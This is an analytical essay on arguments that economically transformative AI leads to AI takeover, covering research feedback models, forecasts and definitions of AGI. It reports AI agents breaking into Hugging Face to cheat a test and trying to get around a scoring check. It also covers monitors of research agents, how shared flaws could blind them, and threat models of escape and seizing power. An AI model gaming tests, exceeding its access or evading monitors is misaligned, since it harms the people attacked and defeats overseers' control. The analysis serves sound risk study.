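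The agents' main project also rested on a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Apparently it didn't, so they could have submitted the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this supposed check, and they never found a general way to do it in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

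Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one we get. It is certainly a warning about how AI agents may behave when there are many of them, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could resist being switched off, as Karnofsky's AIs would have to. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, for reasons the investigators don't know. By that morning, all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

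## From economically transformative AI to decisive power

The usual route from AI that can do most paid work to AI that could take control of the world relies on five linking premises:

1. AI that can do most work can also do AI research.
2. Once AI does the research, progress speeds itself up.
3. The resulting capability becomes power over people and physical resources.
4. Some AI systems use that power against human wishes.
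5. Defenders, including other AIs, fail to stop them.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the next. Some arguments don't need all of them. Karnofsky's argument relies on huge numbers of AI copies rather than on accelerating research, and Carlsmith's six premises start with AI that already understands what it could do with power.

### Doing AI research

AI research looks easy to automate with a machine that can do most office jobs. Researchers read papers, write code and run experiments, all on computers. AI companies also know this work better than any other and have a lot to gain from automating it.

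In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It "collaborates" when it does large chunks under close direction, and it did at least that much in over 90% of the work. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, devising a solution, then testing and deploying it with no human involved.

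This striking increase comes from an early attempt at measurement by Anthropic, which sells Claude and used internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

The main reason for doubt is that software could do most paid work and still lack the abilities that matter most in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. AI may also lack "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, though this may be changing. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers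 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

AI research might be one of the first kinds of work that AI takes over. An AI can quickly test whether a change made a program run faster, whereas it takes much longer to find out whether a head teacher made a good decision. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow for this in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), writing that we might have AGI while being far from AI that improves itself, "or vice versa". If AI research comes first, a forecast of when AI will do most work gives too late a date for the start of any feedback.

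### How research could speed itself up

Let A be how capable AI is, and R how much research effort goes into improving it. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a common version, the speed at which A increases is proportional to:

R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- λ is the return to research effort. If λ = 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
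- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β = 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so growth slows down whenever β is above zero. If AI supplies the research, however, R rises along with A. Replacing R with A, and dividing by A to get a growth rate, gives:

A^(λ − β)

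Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table is based on the assumptions that λ = 1 and that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 13% less time than the last | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 10 years |
| 1.25 | about 19% more time than the last | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. With β = 0.8, the equation implies that A becomes infinite after 7.7 years, which is physically impossible, as is the infinity in the version that Chalmers discusses. The equation is more useful for showing how much depends on β, since a modest error in estimating it could turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

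Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* makes an assumption much more favourable to an explosion, equivalent to β = 0. As Thorstad (2024) describes the model in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, arguing that computing capacity had kept doubling under roughly constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the effort grew greatly. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry sustained Moore's law only by putting in far more money and people.

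This is a serious problem for Bostrom's figures. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish get caught first. For example, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the problems themselves get harder.

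He is probably right that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, but the model already allows for it. The fishing argument gives good reason to think β is above zero, but to rule out acceleration it would have to show that β is above λ.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But it is hard to say how large a linear gain in Elo is. With a 400-point advantage, a player can expect to score about 91%, and with an 800-point advantage, about 99%, so a steady rise in rating can turn an even contest into a near-certain win. The argument counts against the claim that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, but it doesn't show that the gains are too small to matter.

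He is also arguing against an ambitious hypothesis, that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A smaller jump could still matter a great deal if only one company's AI made it.

### Evidence about the feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI could improve rapidly through better software alone, without more chips. Estimates of how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms suggest to them that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. They consider two obstacles: training a new AI from scratch takes months, and researchers often need expensive experiments to find improvements. They reply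 that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both might get faster as AI improves.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, with software and computing power combined. The estimates are for what would happen once AI could automate AI research, so they are not probabilities for a particular calendar year.

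Even three extra years of progress in one year would be a big change for a government trying to write safety rules. But that is much slower than some older scenarios, which take weeks or hours, and it might still leave AI far short of Chalmers's AI++.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the computing power available. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

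- Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.
- Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score of the best models.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity in turn, which works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the productivity gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI was making them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point if the whole gain came over those 16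 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

Changing one assumption reverses this result. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

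But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and Anthropic's assessment supports this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. So the conclusion is probably right for now, despite the doubtful inputs.

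Claude leads 26% of the research, yet the research is less than twice as fast. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the whole would speed up only 1.35 times if the rest went no faster than before. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. That could change quickly if AI took over the reviewing, so the present speed is a poor guide to the speed under full automation. Substantial acceleration could also come before full automation. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility. They also noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from productivity surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

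Computing power may be a harder bottleneck to overcome. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million brilliant AI researchers would be much less useful if most of them were waiting for chips to run experiments on. Some improvements to algorithms also help mainly in very large training runs, so a company that discovered them might not benefit until it had built more data centres.

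Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. A company that saw the early improvements might think an intelligence explosion had begun when it was about to run out of easy gains.

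### From capability to power

An AI that is getting better at AI research might not be getting better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI, to continue. They think acceleration is more likely to come first in areas where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. An AI could therefore make rapid progress on proofs while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

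In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asks whether future AI might learn these skills from areas where data is easier to collect. If it could, narrow progress would turn into broad progress much sooner.

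Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. An AI system has the same capability wherever it runs, but even a broadly capable system's power depends on what people let it do. In their example, Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", proving mathematical theorems and writing novels are capabilities, while ordering materials and directing experiments require access to the world that somebody has to provide.

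They conclude that people can keep AI as a tool, however capable it becomes, and that companies will have strong business reasons not to deploy it without adequate oversight. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy.

The distinction is useful, but it also makes some definitions of AGI more worrying. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work depends on the world as well as on the AI. For example, a medical researcher has to run experiments on people, so an AI that isn't allowed to do this can't fully do the job. An AI that actually does most jobs must therefore already have much of the access those jobs require. By the time a forecast of such an AI comes true, people will have handed over a lot of power.

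AI-run companies are one way this could happen. A chief executive needs a bank account, the authority to sign contracts and employees who follow instructions. If AI made better decisions than human executives, owners would want to give it all of these, and it could then rent data centres or pay people to build factories without owning any robots. There could soon be many such companies if AI makes the economy grow much faster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether automation could speed up growth about tenfold. One reason it might is that an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human population. The paper also considers nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

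However, companies have power only because other people cooperate with them. Shareholders can replace an AI executive, courts can freeze its accounts and workers can walk out. An AI that controlled half the economy on paper might quickly lose its power if people stopped accepting its instructions, but they might be slow to stop if their wages and food supply depended on it. How long people have relied on the AI therefore matters as much as its market share.

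Hacking is a stronger counterexample to the claim that people decide how much power AI gets. Nobody gave the agents that broke into Hugging Face permission to attack it. Hacking may also be among the AI abilities that improve fastest, because success is often easy to check. But control of a computer network gives an AI only indirect control of the physical world. People still have to supply the electricity and replace broken equipment, at least until robots can do so reliably.

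People may also hand over power voluntarily because doing so gets them better results. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic let Claude take the lead in about a quarter of the work of building its successors. By then, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on the company's most-used internal platform. So a transfer that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to take decades across the economy can take months inside an AI company. Anthropic kept people in charge, though, and a hospital or an army would probably move more slowly.

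Capability does not automatically lead to power on any of these routes. Thorstad argues that people who replace Bostrom's superintelligence with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking and social influence, must still show in detail how these could lead to an existential catastrophe. He notes growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. AI might threaten humanity in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that any alarming ability would be enough.

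### Using power against people

The argument requires only that some AI systems turn against people, so this premise is easier to satisfy than it might seem. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action of its research agents before the action takes effect. In August 2026, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made over a billion decisions that month, so it blocked more than 20,000. Many of these may have been harmless mistakes. Even so, behaviour that is rare per decision happens often when there are enough agents, and the same might be true of serious disobedience.

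Known incidents, however, fall far short of an attempt to seize control of humanity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to cheat on a test. They clearly broke rules that their developers cared about, but anyone who expects a takeover also has to explain why AI would seek permanent control over people. Thorstad, in the other paper, finds the argument for power-seeking weakest on this point. Instrumental convergence is a possible answer, but most goals would not make a war with humanity worthwhile.

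The number of disobedient systems also affects whether anyone can stop them. If one agent in a million turns against people, it will probably face a huge number of obedient ones. But if all the agents share a flaw because they are copies of one model, they might all turn at once, leaving far fewer AIs to help stop them. So critics who dismiss the danger because individual agents rarely misbehave also need to consider whether the agents' failures are independent.

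### Defenders

The best reason to expect defenders to succeed is that they will have AI too. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading US companies, and expected new abilities to keep spreading quickly. If they are right, a rogue AI would face other AIs nearly as capable, belonging to people who also controlled most of the world's money, weapons and power stations.

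But this reassurance is weaker if AI research speeds up. When progress is three times as fast, a company that is six months ahead has a lead worth eighteen months of progress at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill between companies could then produce a large difference in power, with less time to put safeguards in place. Similarly, Thorstad argues that if powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have longer to compete with it and people have longer to react.

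Defenders also have to notice that something is wrong. At Anthropic, a second monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most important cases reach a person. Defenders need AI to watch 30,000 agents, and this is a sensible way to use it, but it makes them dependent on the monitors. If the monitors ran on models with the same flaws as the agents, they might miss the behaviour that people most needed to know about.

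People can still act once they know about a problem, and they can obstruct AI's physical expansion. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such pauses and cancellations are obstacles to an AI that needs more computing power, but they are weaker evidence that people could stop an AI that had already copied itself to servers around the world and was trying to avoid attention.

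### Gradual disempowerment needs fewer premises

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't require AI to speed up AI research, because AI that became competitive with people over fifty years could still take over most of their roles. It also doesn't require any AI to act against human wishes, so there may be no attack for defenders to stop.

Rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore doesn't answer this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can choose to keep AI as a tool is a much more direct reply. Its success depends on whether people can keep making that choice together when any one company or government could gain by abandoning it.

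## How an automation date becomes a takeover date

People who repeat a forecast often leave out the definition behind it. Suppose a forecaster estimates that AGI will arrive by 2031, and a footnote defines AGI as AI that can do most paid work. A journalist reports that AGI may arrive by 2031. A reader who knows the term from arguments about human extinction then concludes that the danger begins in 2031. The forecast may be sound and the report accurate, but nobody has given a reason to think that AI that can do most paid work could also cause human extinction.

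How wrong the reader is depends mainly on the lag between AI that can do most paid work and AI that could overpower humanity.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of crossing the economic threshold, meaning that it can do most paid work, in each year from 2027 to 2033. It then has a 50% chance of crossing by the end of 2031. Suppose also that AI capable of taking over the world, or "takeover-level AI" for short, follows in one of these ways:

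- at once (20%);
- two years later (20%);
- at least five years later, or never (60%).

If it follows at once, it exists by the end of 2031 whenever AI crosses the threshold by then, which has a 50% chance. If it takes two years, AI must cross by the end of 2029, which has a 30% chance. A lag of five years is too long even if AI crosses in 2027. The chance of takeover-level AI by the end of 2031 is therefore:

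0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16

Suppose that takeover-level AI, once it exists, has a 20% chance of taking over. The risk from AI that exists by the end of 2031 is then 20% of 16%, or 3.2%. A reader who treats the 50% as the chance of takeover-level AI gets 10%, which is about three times as high.

All these numbers are invented, and someone who expects a short lag would get a very different answer. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in 2023 Davidson expected AI to take about three years to get from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. If takeover-level AI always came one year after the economic threshold, its chance by the end of 2031 would be 40%, so reading it as 50% would be a fairly small mistake. But the one-year lag in Davidson's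 forecast starts when AI can do all jobs, which is later than when it can do most of them, and significantly superhuman AI might still be unable to take over.

Using a single 20% chance of takeover is also too simple. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A longer lag would presumably give people more time to prepare. If the chance of takeover were 30% with no lag and 10% with a two-year lag, the total risk in the example would be 3.6%.

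### When the danger comes first

Takeover-level AI could also arrive before AI can do most paid work. Suppose it comes two years earlier (60%) or at the same time (40%). In the first case, it exists by the end of 2031 if AI crosses the economic threshold by the end of 2033, which has a 70% chance. The calculation is now:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

If takeover-level AI would have a 20% chance of taking over, the overall risk of takeover is 12.4%. A reader who treats 50% as the chance of takeover-level AI still gets 10%, which is now too low.

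| By the end of | AI can do most paid work | Takeover-level AI, if it usually comes later | Takeover-level AI, if it often comes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 22% |
| 2028 | 20% | 4% | 32% |
| 2029 | 30% | 8% | 42% |
| 2030 | 40% | 12% | 52% |
| 2031 | 50% | 16% | 62% |

The last column implies a 12% chance that takeover-level AI already exists by the end of 2026. Someone who is sure that it doesn't can rule those cases out, which leaves about a 57% chance of takeover-level AI and a 43% chance of AI that can do most paid work by the end of 2031. The economic forecast therefore still understates the danger.

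Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the important date is the "point of no return", when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. This could be years before any AI controls the world.

He gave three examples. A company might have a superhuman AI safely locked away while its competitors were about to release their own, with no time left to persuade them not to. Fairly weak AIs might be making so much money that nobody could get political support for slowing down. Or AI that was good at little except persuasion might have made public debate so tribal that governments could no longer take the risk seriously. The last two examples don't require AI capable of takeover, so people who treat the forecast arrival of such AI as their deadline could also act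 too late.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, from December 2020, compares the point of no return with the time when AI visibly speeds up the world economy. He argues that different abilities could bring about each of them, after different delays, so there is no reason to assume that they will come together. He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

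- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might happily pay for its advice.
- Speeding up the economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established companies, which may take longer than winning a war or a political struggle. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
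- An AI with bad goals may only have to stop people from interfering. If its developers already think that their safety methods worked, it just has to encourage them.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it had little effect on the economy.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in the world economy didn't really pick up until around 1850. A large shift in power therefore needn't be visible in world GDP. The precedent is weaker evidence about AI, as he warns, because people can probably find others that point the other way.

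One of his other reasons is doubtful. He writes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. But if Thorstad is right about the limits of nuclear weapons, there may not yet be any actors who can cause such a catastrophe.

Kokotajlo makes a good case that economic growth is a poor guide to the danger from AI. He is less convincing when he claims that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, and he accepts that it could come years after. He is also comparing its timing with that of visible economic effects, which may appear well after AI is able to do most paid work. If the forecast is about that ability, as in the worked example, the point of no return is less likely to come first.

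### Forecasts that state the link

Some prominent texts give both a date for AGI and a warning about catastrophe. They equivocate only if nothing connects the two.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published *The case for AGI by 2030*, which describes AGI roughly as AI that matches people at most knowledge work. The October 2026 update, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, requires AGI to be able to do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, and puts the chance of such a system by 2035 at more than 50%.

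The article describes what would have to happen between this forecast and extreme danger, so the forecast alone does not imply a greater than 50% chance of extreme danger by 2035. AI is best at coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, which have a lot in common with AI research. AI assistance could therefore start a feedback loop that fits three to five years of progress into less than one, "potentially taking us from near AGI to far beyond AGI in a few months". Millions of well-coordinated agents with access to robots "could leave the world's infrastructure and economy under AI control".

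The article gives some links between AGI and takeover, including faster AI research, coordination among agents and access to robots. But "could" and "potentially" both imply probabilities below 100%, and the figure of more than 50% applies only to AGI. The 2025 version also called the place where people draw the AGI line "ultimately arbitrary" and said that what matters is whether AI could start to accelerate AI research. A date for that is more useful to someone worried about takeover than a date for AGI, though several more steps would have to follow before a takeover.

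In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario that 80,000 Hours describes as a story of how the world might get to AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the organisation's podcast, says that in the scenario AI advances rapidly to superintelligence between those dates, and that a race between the United States and China makes this more dangerous. Kokotajlo says in the interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten AI minds get to decide almost everything, and that nobody yet knows how to specify those minds' values.

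This is not equivocation, because anyone who thinks three years is too short can say so. But a scenario is a weak argument for a date. It can show how one event might lead to the next without showing that the whole sequence is likely. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, it has only a 33% chance of coming true. But a takeover could also happen in some way the scenario leaves out, so a takeover may be more likely than the scenario.

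When Kokotajlo later moved his dates back, two articles had headings that presented his date for autonomous coding as a date for human extinction. The Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, though the article's first sentence says that he had delayed his forecast of when AI would be able to code autonomously and so speed up its own development towards superintelligence. *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (Clarke, January 2026) covered the change under a heading about the "Timeline for Humanity's End".

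Delaying autonomous coding by three years would delay a takeover by three years only if the time between the two stayed the same. Companies might have many more chips by then, which could shorten that time. They might also have better safeguards, which could lengthen it or prevent the takeover.

### Warnings about a specific ability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) avoids this problem in his main warning by not attaching the date to AGI. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same flawed goals as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

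This passage treats ability and motive separately. The date is for the ability, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents might misuse it. The 6–12 month estimate is the weaker part, because Amodei supports it only with how quickly AI is improving. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than the trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise and far short of permanent disempowerment. Amodei states another link when he says the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

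Even this warning changed slightly when others repeated it. Amodei gave a date for when a swarm would be able to carry out an attack. Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026) reports that a swarm could take control of large parts of the internet within six to twelve months, which can sound like a date for the attack itself.

The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that AI companies will "soon" have superhuman systems that can hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he also warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon isn't equivocating either, because he expects the AI he thinks is dangerous to arrive soon. But he can't use a forecast about office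 work as evidence for "soon". He needs reasons to expect AI that can gain power soon, which is a much bolder prediction.

### AI Now's complaint

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, says that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. By this reasoning, the world should build more data centres and let AGI solve the problem.

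Hopeful claims about AGI involve the same substitution. People treat a forecast of AI that can do most paid work as a forecast that climate change will be solved. AI Now points out that solving it would also take political will and international cooperation. The institute is right to ask how AGI would produce the promised benefits. It adds that older promises of technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem.

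AI Now thinks that arguments about existential risk often have the same effect as the industry's promises, because they make AI systems look all-powerful "when in reality they're flawed". This is less convincing as an objection to the arguments themselves. Flawed software can still do a lot of harm, and several arguments for catastrophe don't require an all-powerful AI. An argument can also be true even if it helps companies attract investment.

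It also cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is relevant to companies' promises of AGI soon, but it doesn't show that current approaches are safe, because those researchers might not count a system as AGI even if it were decisive in a cyberwar.

### The same mistake by sceptics

Someone who dismisses the danger can also treat an economic date as the date of danger. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* records several arguments of this kind that Kokotajlo had heard:

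- Transformative AI can't be less than five years away, because AI would already be boosting the world economy.
- World growth has been stagnating for about a century, so transformative AI is very unlikely.
- Anyone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must see close to a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by 8% a year by 2025.

The world economy grew nowhere near that fast in 2025. If the last argument were sound, this should have made people who expected transformative AI by 2032 much less confident. But the argument assumes that AI must affect growth gradually for years before it transforms anything, which Kokotajlo disputes. He mentions Yudkowsky's idea that regulation could keep AI from changing the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around it. In that case, growth figures would not show that transformative AI was close.

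Slow adoption leads to a similar mistake. *My AI Opinions*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. In that time, companies have to release the AI, satisfy regulators and train it for particular uses. If such AI exists in 2031 and the gap is ten years, a sceptic could correctly predict that AI will not do half of knowledge-work jobs until 2041. It wouldn't follow that the world is safe until then, because an AI in a laboratory in 2031 might be able to hack its way out even if no company had started using it.

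If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI gets power mainly from the access people give it, slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen within a few years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI will take access without permission.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because he thought companies would be able to develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could deploy each generation of AI widely in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. If he is right, normal growth is evidence that the point of no return isn't close. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

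### Urgency when nobody knows the lag

Someone can avoid all these mistakes and still think that people should act now. Suppose a government needs three years to build safeguards and starts only when AI can do most paid work. In the version of the example where takeover-level AI usually comes later, there is still a 40% chance that it comes immediately or two years later, before the safeguards are ready. In the version where it often comes earlier, the safeguards are always late. The government therefore has good reason to start early, even if it sees only a 16% chance of takeover-level AI by the end of 2031.

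Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successors is "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Readers can act on this warning without believing that such AI will arrive in any particular year, though they need some idea of how likely it is.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He thinks slowing down, as Amodei proposes, isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

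Häggström's criticism of Amodei's actual offer is strong. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it won't use the model for research into more capable AI. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits would lengthen the lag by 84 days, which would make little difference to a government that needed three years. Amodei does call the policy an experiment and a "first small step".

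The metaphor is less convincing as an argument for stopping completely. A driver who stops in fog loses only some time, whereas Amodei thinks a pause would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also doubts a pause is feasible. The argument still needs at least a rough estimate of the lag, because an edge at an unknown distance isn't necessarily close. The driver can keep going for a while if the canyon is probably 500 km away, but even 50 km/h is reckless if it is probably within 500 metres.

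Better evidence could move that estimate in either direction. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that people have to plan even though nobody can predict the future with complete confidence, and that the search for evidence should be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". If AI had been doing most paid work for several years and still couldn't break into well-defended networks or carry out long plans in secret, it would be reasonable to expect a longer lag. If AI could already do both while it was still bad at most jobs, waiting for an automation date would be a mistake.

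## When a changed test for AGI is a moved goalpost

People who expect rapid progress in AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. When a machine passes a test that was supposed to show intelligence, the sceptics reply that real intelligence takes something harder. Sceptics, in turn, accuse AI companies of making the test easier. For example, TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* complains that companies can redefine AGI to suit "whatever their newest model happens to do well". Both accusations matter for forecasts because changing the test can make a prediction come true early or keep it from ever coming true.

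### Chess, conversation and the AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes two cases. People treated chess as a stand-in for thinking until Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then chess suddenly seemed less important. Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950, and when GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, the news got little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade each of these abilities to a mechanical skill to keep humanity special.

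He may be right about the motive, but people can be right to revise a test even if their motive is bad. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent had good reason to reconsider.

The article also mentions a friend of its author who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. They probably would have, but the only fluent speakers they had met were people, so they would have assumed that the machine had a person's other abilities too.

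In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus criticises how promoters treat the definition of AGI. He objects to economic definitions because separate specialised programs could automate every job without any of them being general. He also objects to defining AGI as whatever current models do, and to writing whole essays about AGI without defining it. He says his own standard hasn't changed since 2023: intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to ours.

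Marcus is right that automating every job would not require a general system. His account of the history is weaker, because OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in economic terms in 2018, before the broader 2023 wording that he prefers. His standard is also easy to keep fixed because it is so loose. Two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a particular model had met it.

### When it is fair to change a test

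A written driving test is a proxy for knowing the rules of the road. If people started passing it by memorising the answers, and then drove the wrong way around roundabouts, it would be fair for the authorities to change the test.

Likewise, changing a test for AGI is legitimate if its supporters offered it only as a proxy for some ability, and machines passed it without gaining that ability. It is moving the goalposts if they said that passing would be enough, then dropped the test because a machine passed.

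Some cases are mixed. Supporters may have called a test sufficient, and then a machine passes it while plainly lacking the ability the test was meant to detect. They should drop the test, but they should also admit that they were wrong, and other people should trust their next test a bit less. Or supporters may have called the test a proxy and then replaced it without checking whether the machine had the ability. They should still explain why they replaced it.

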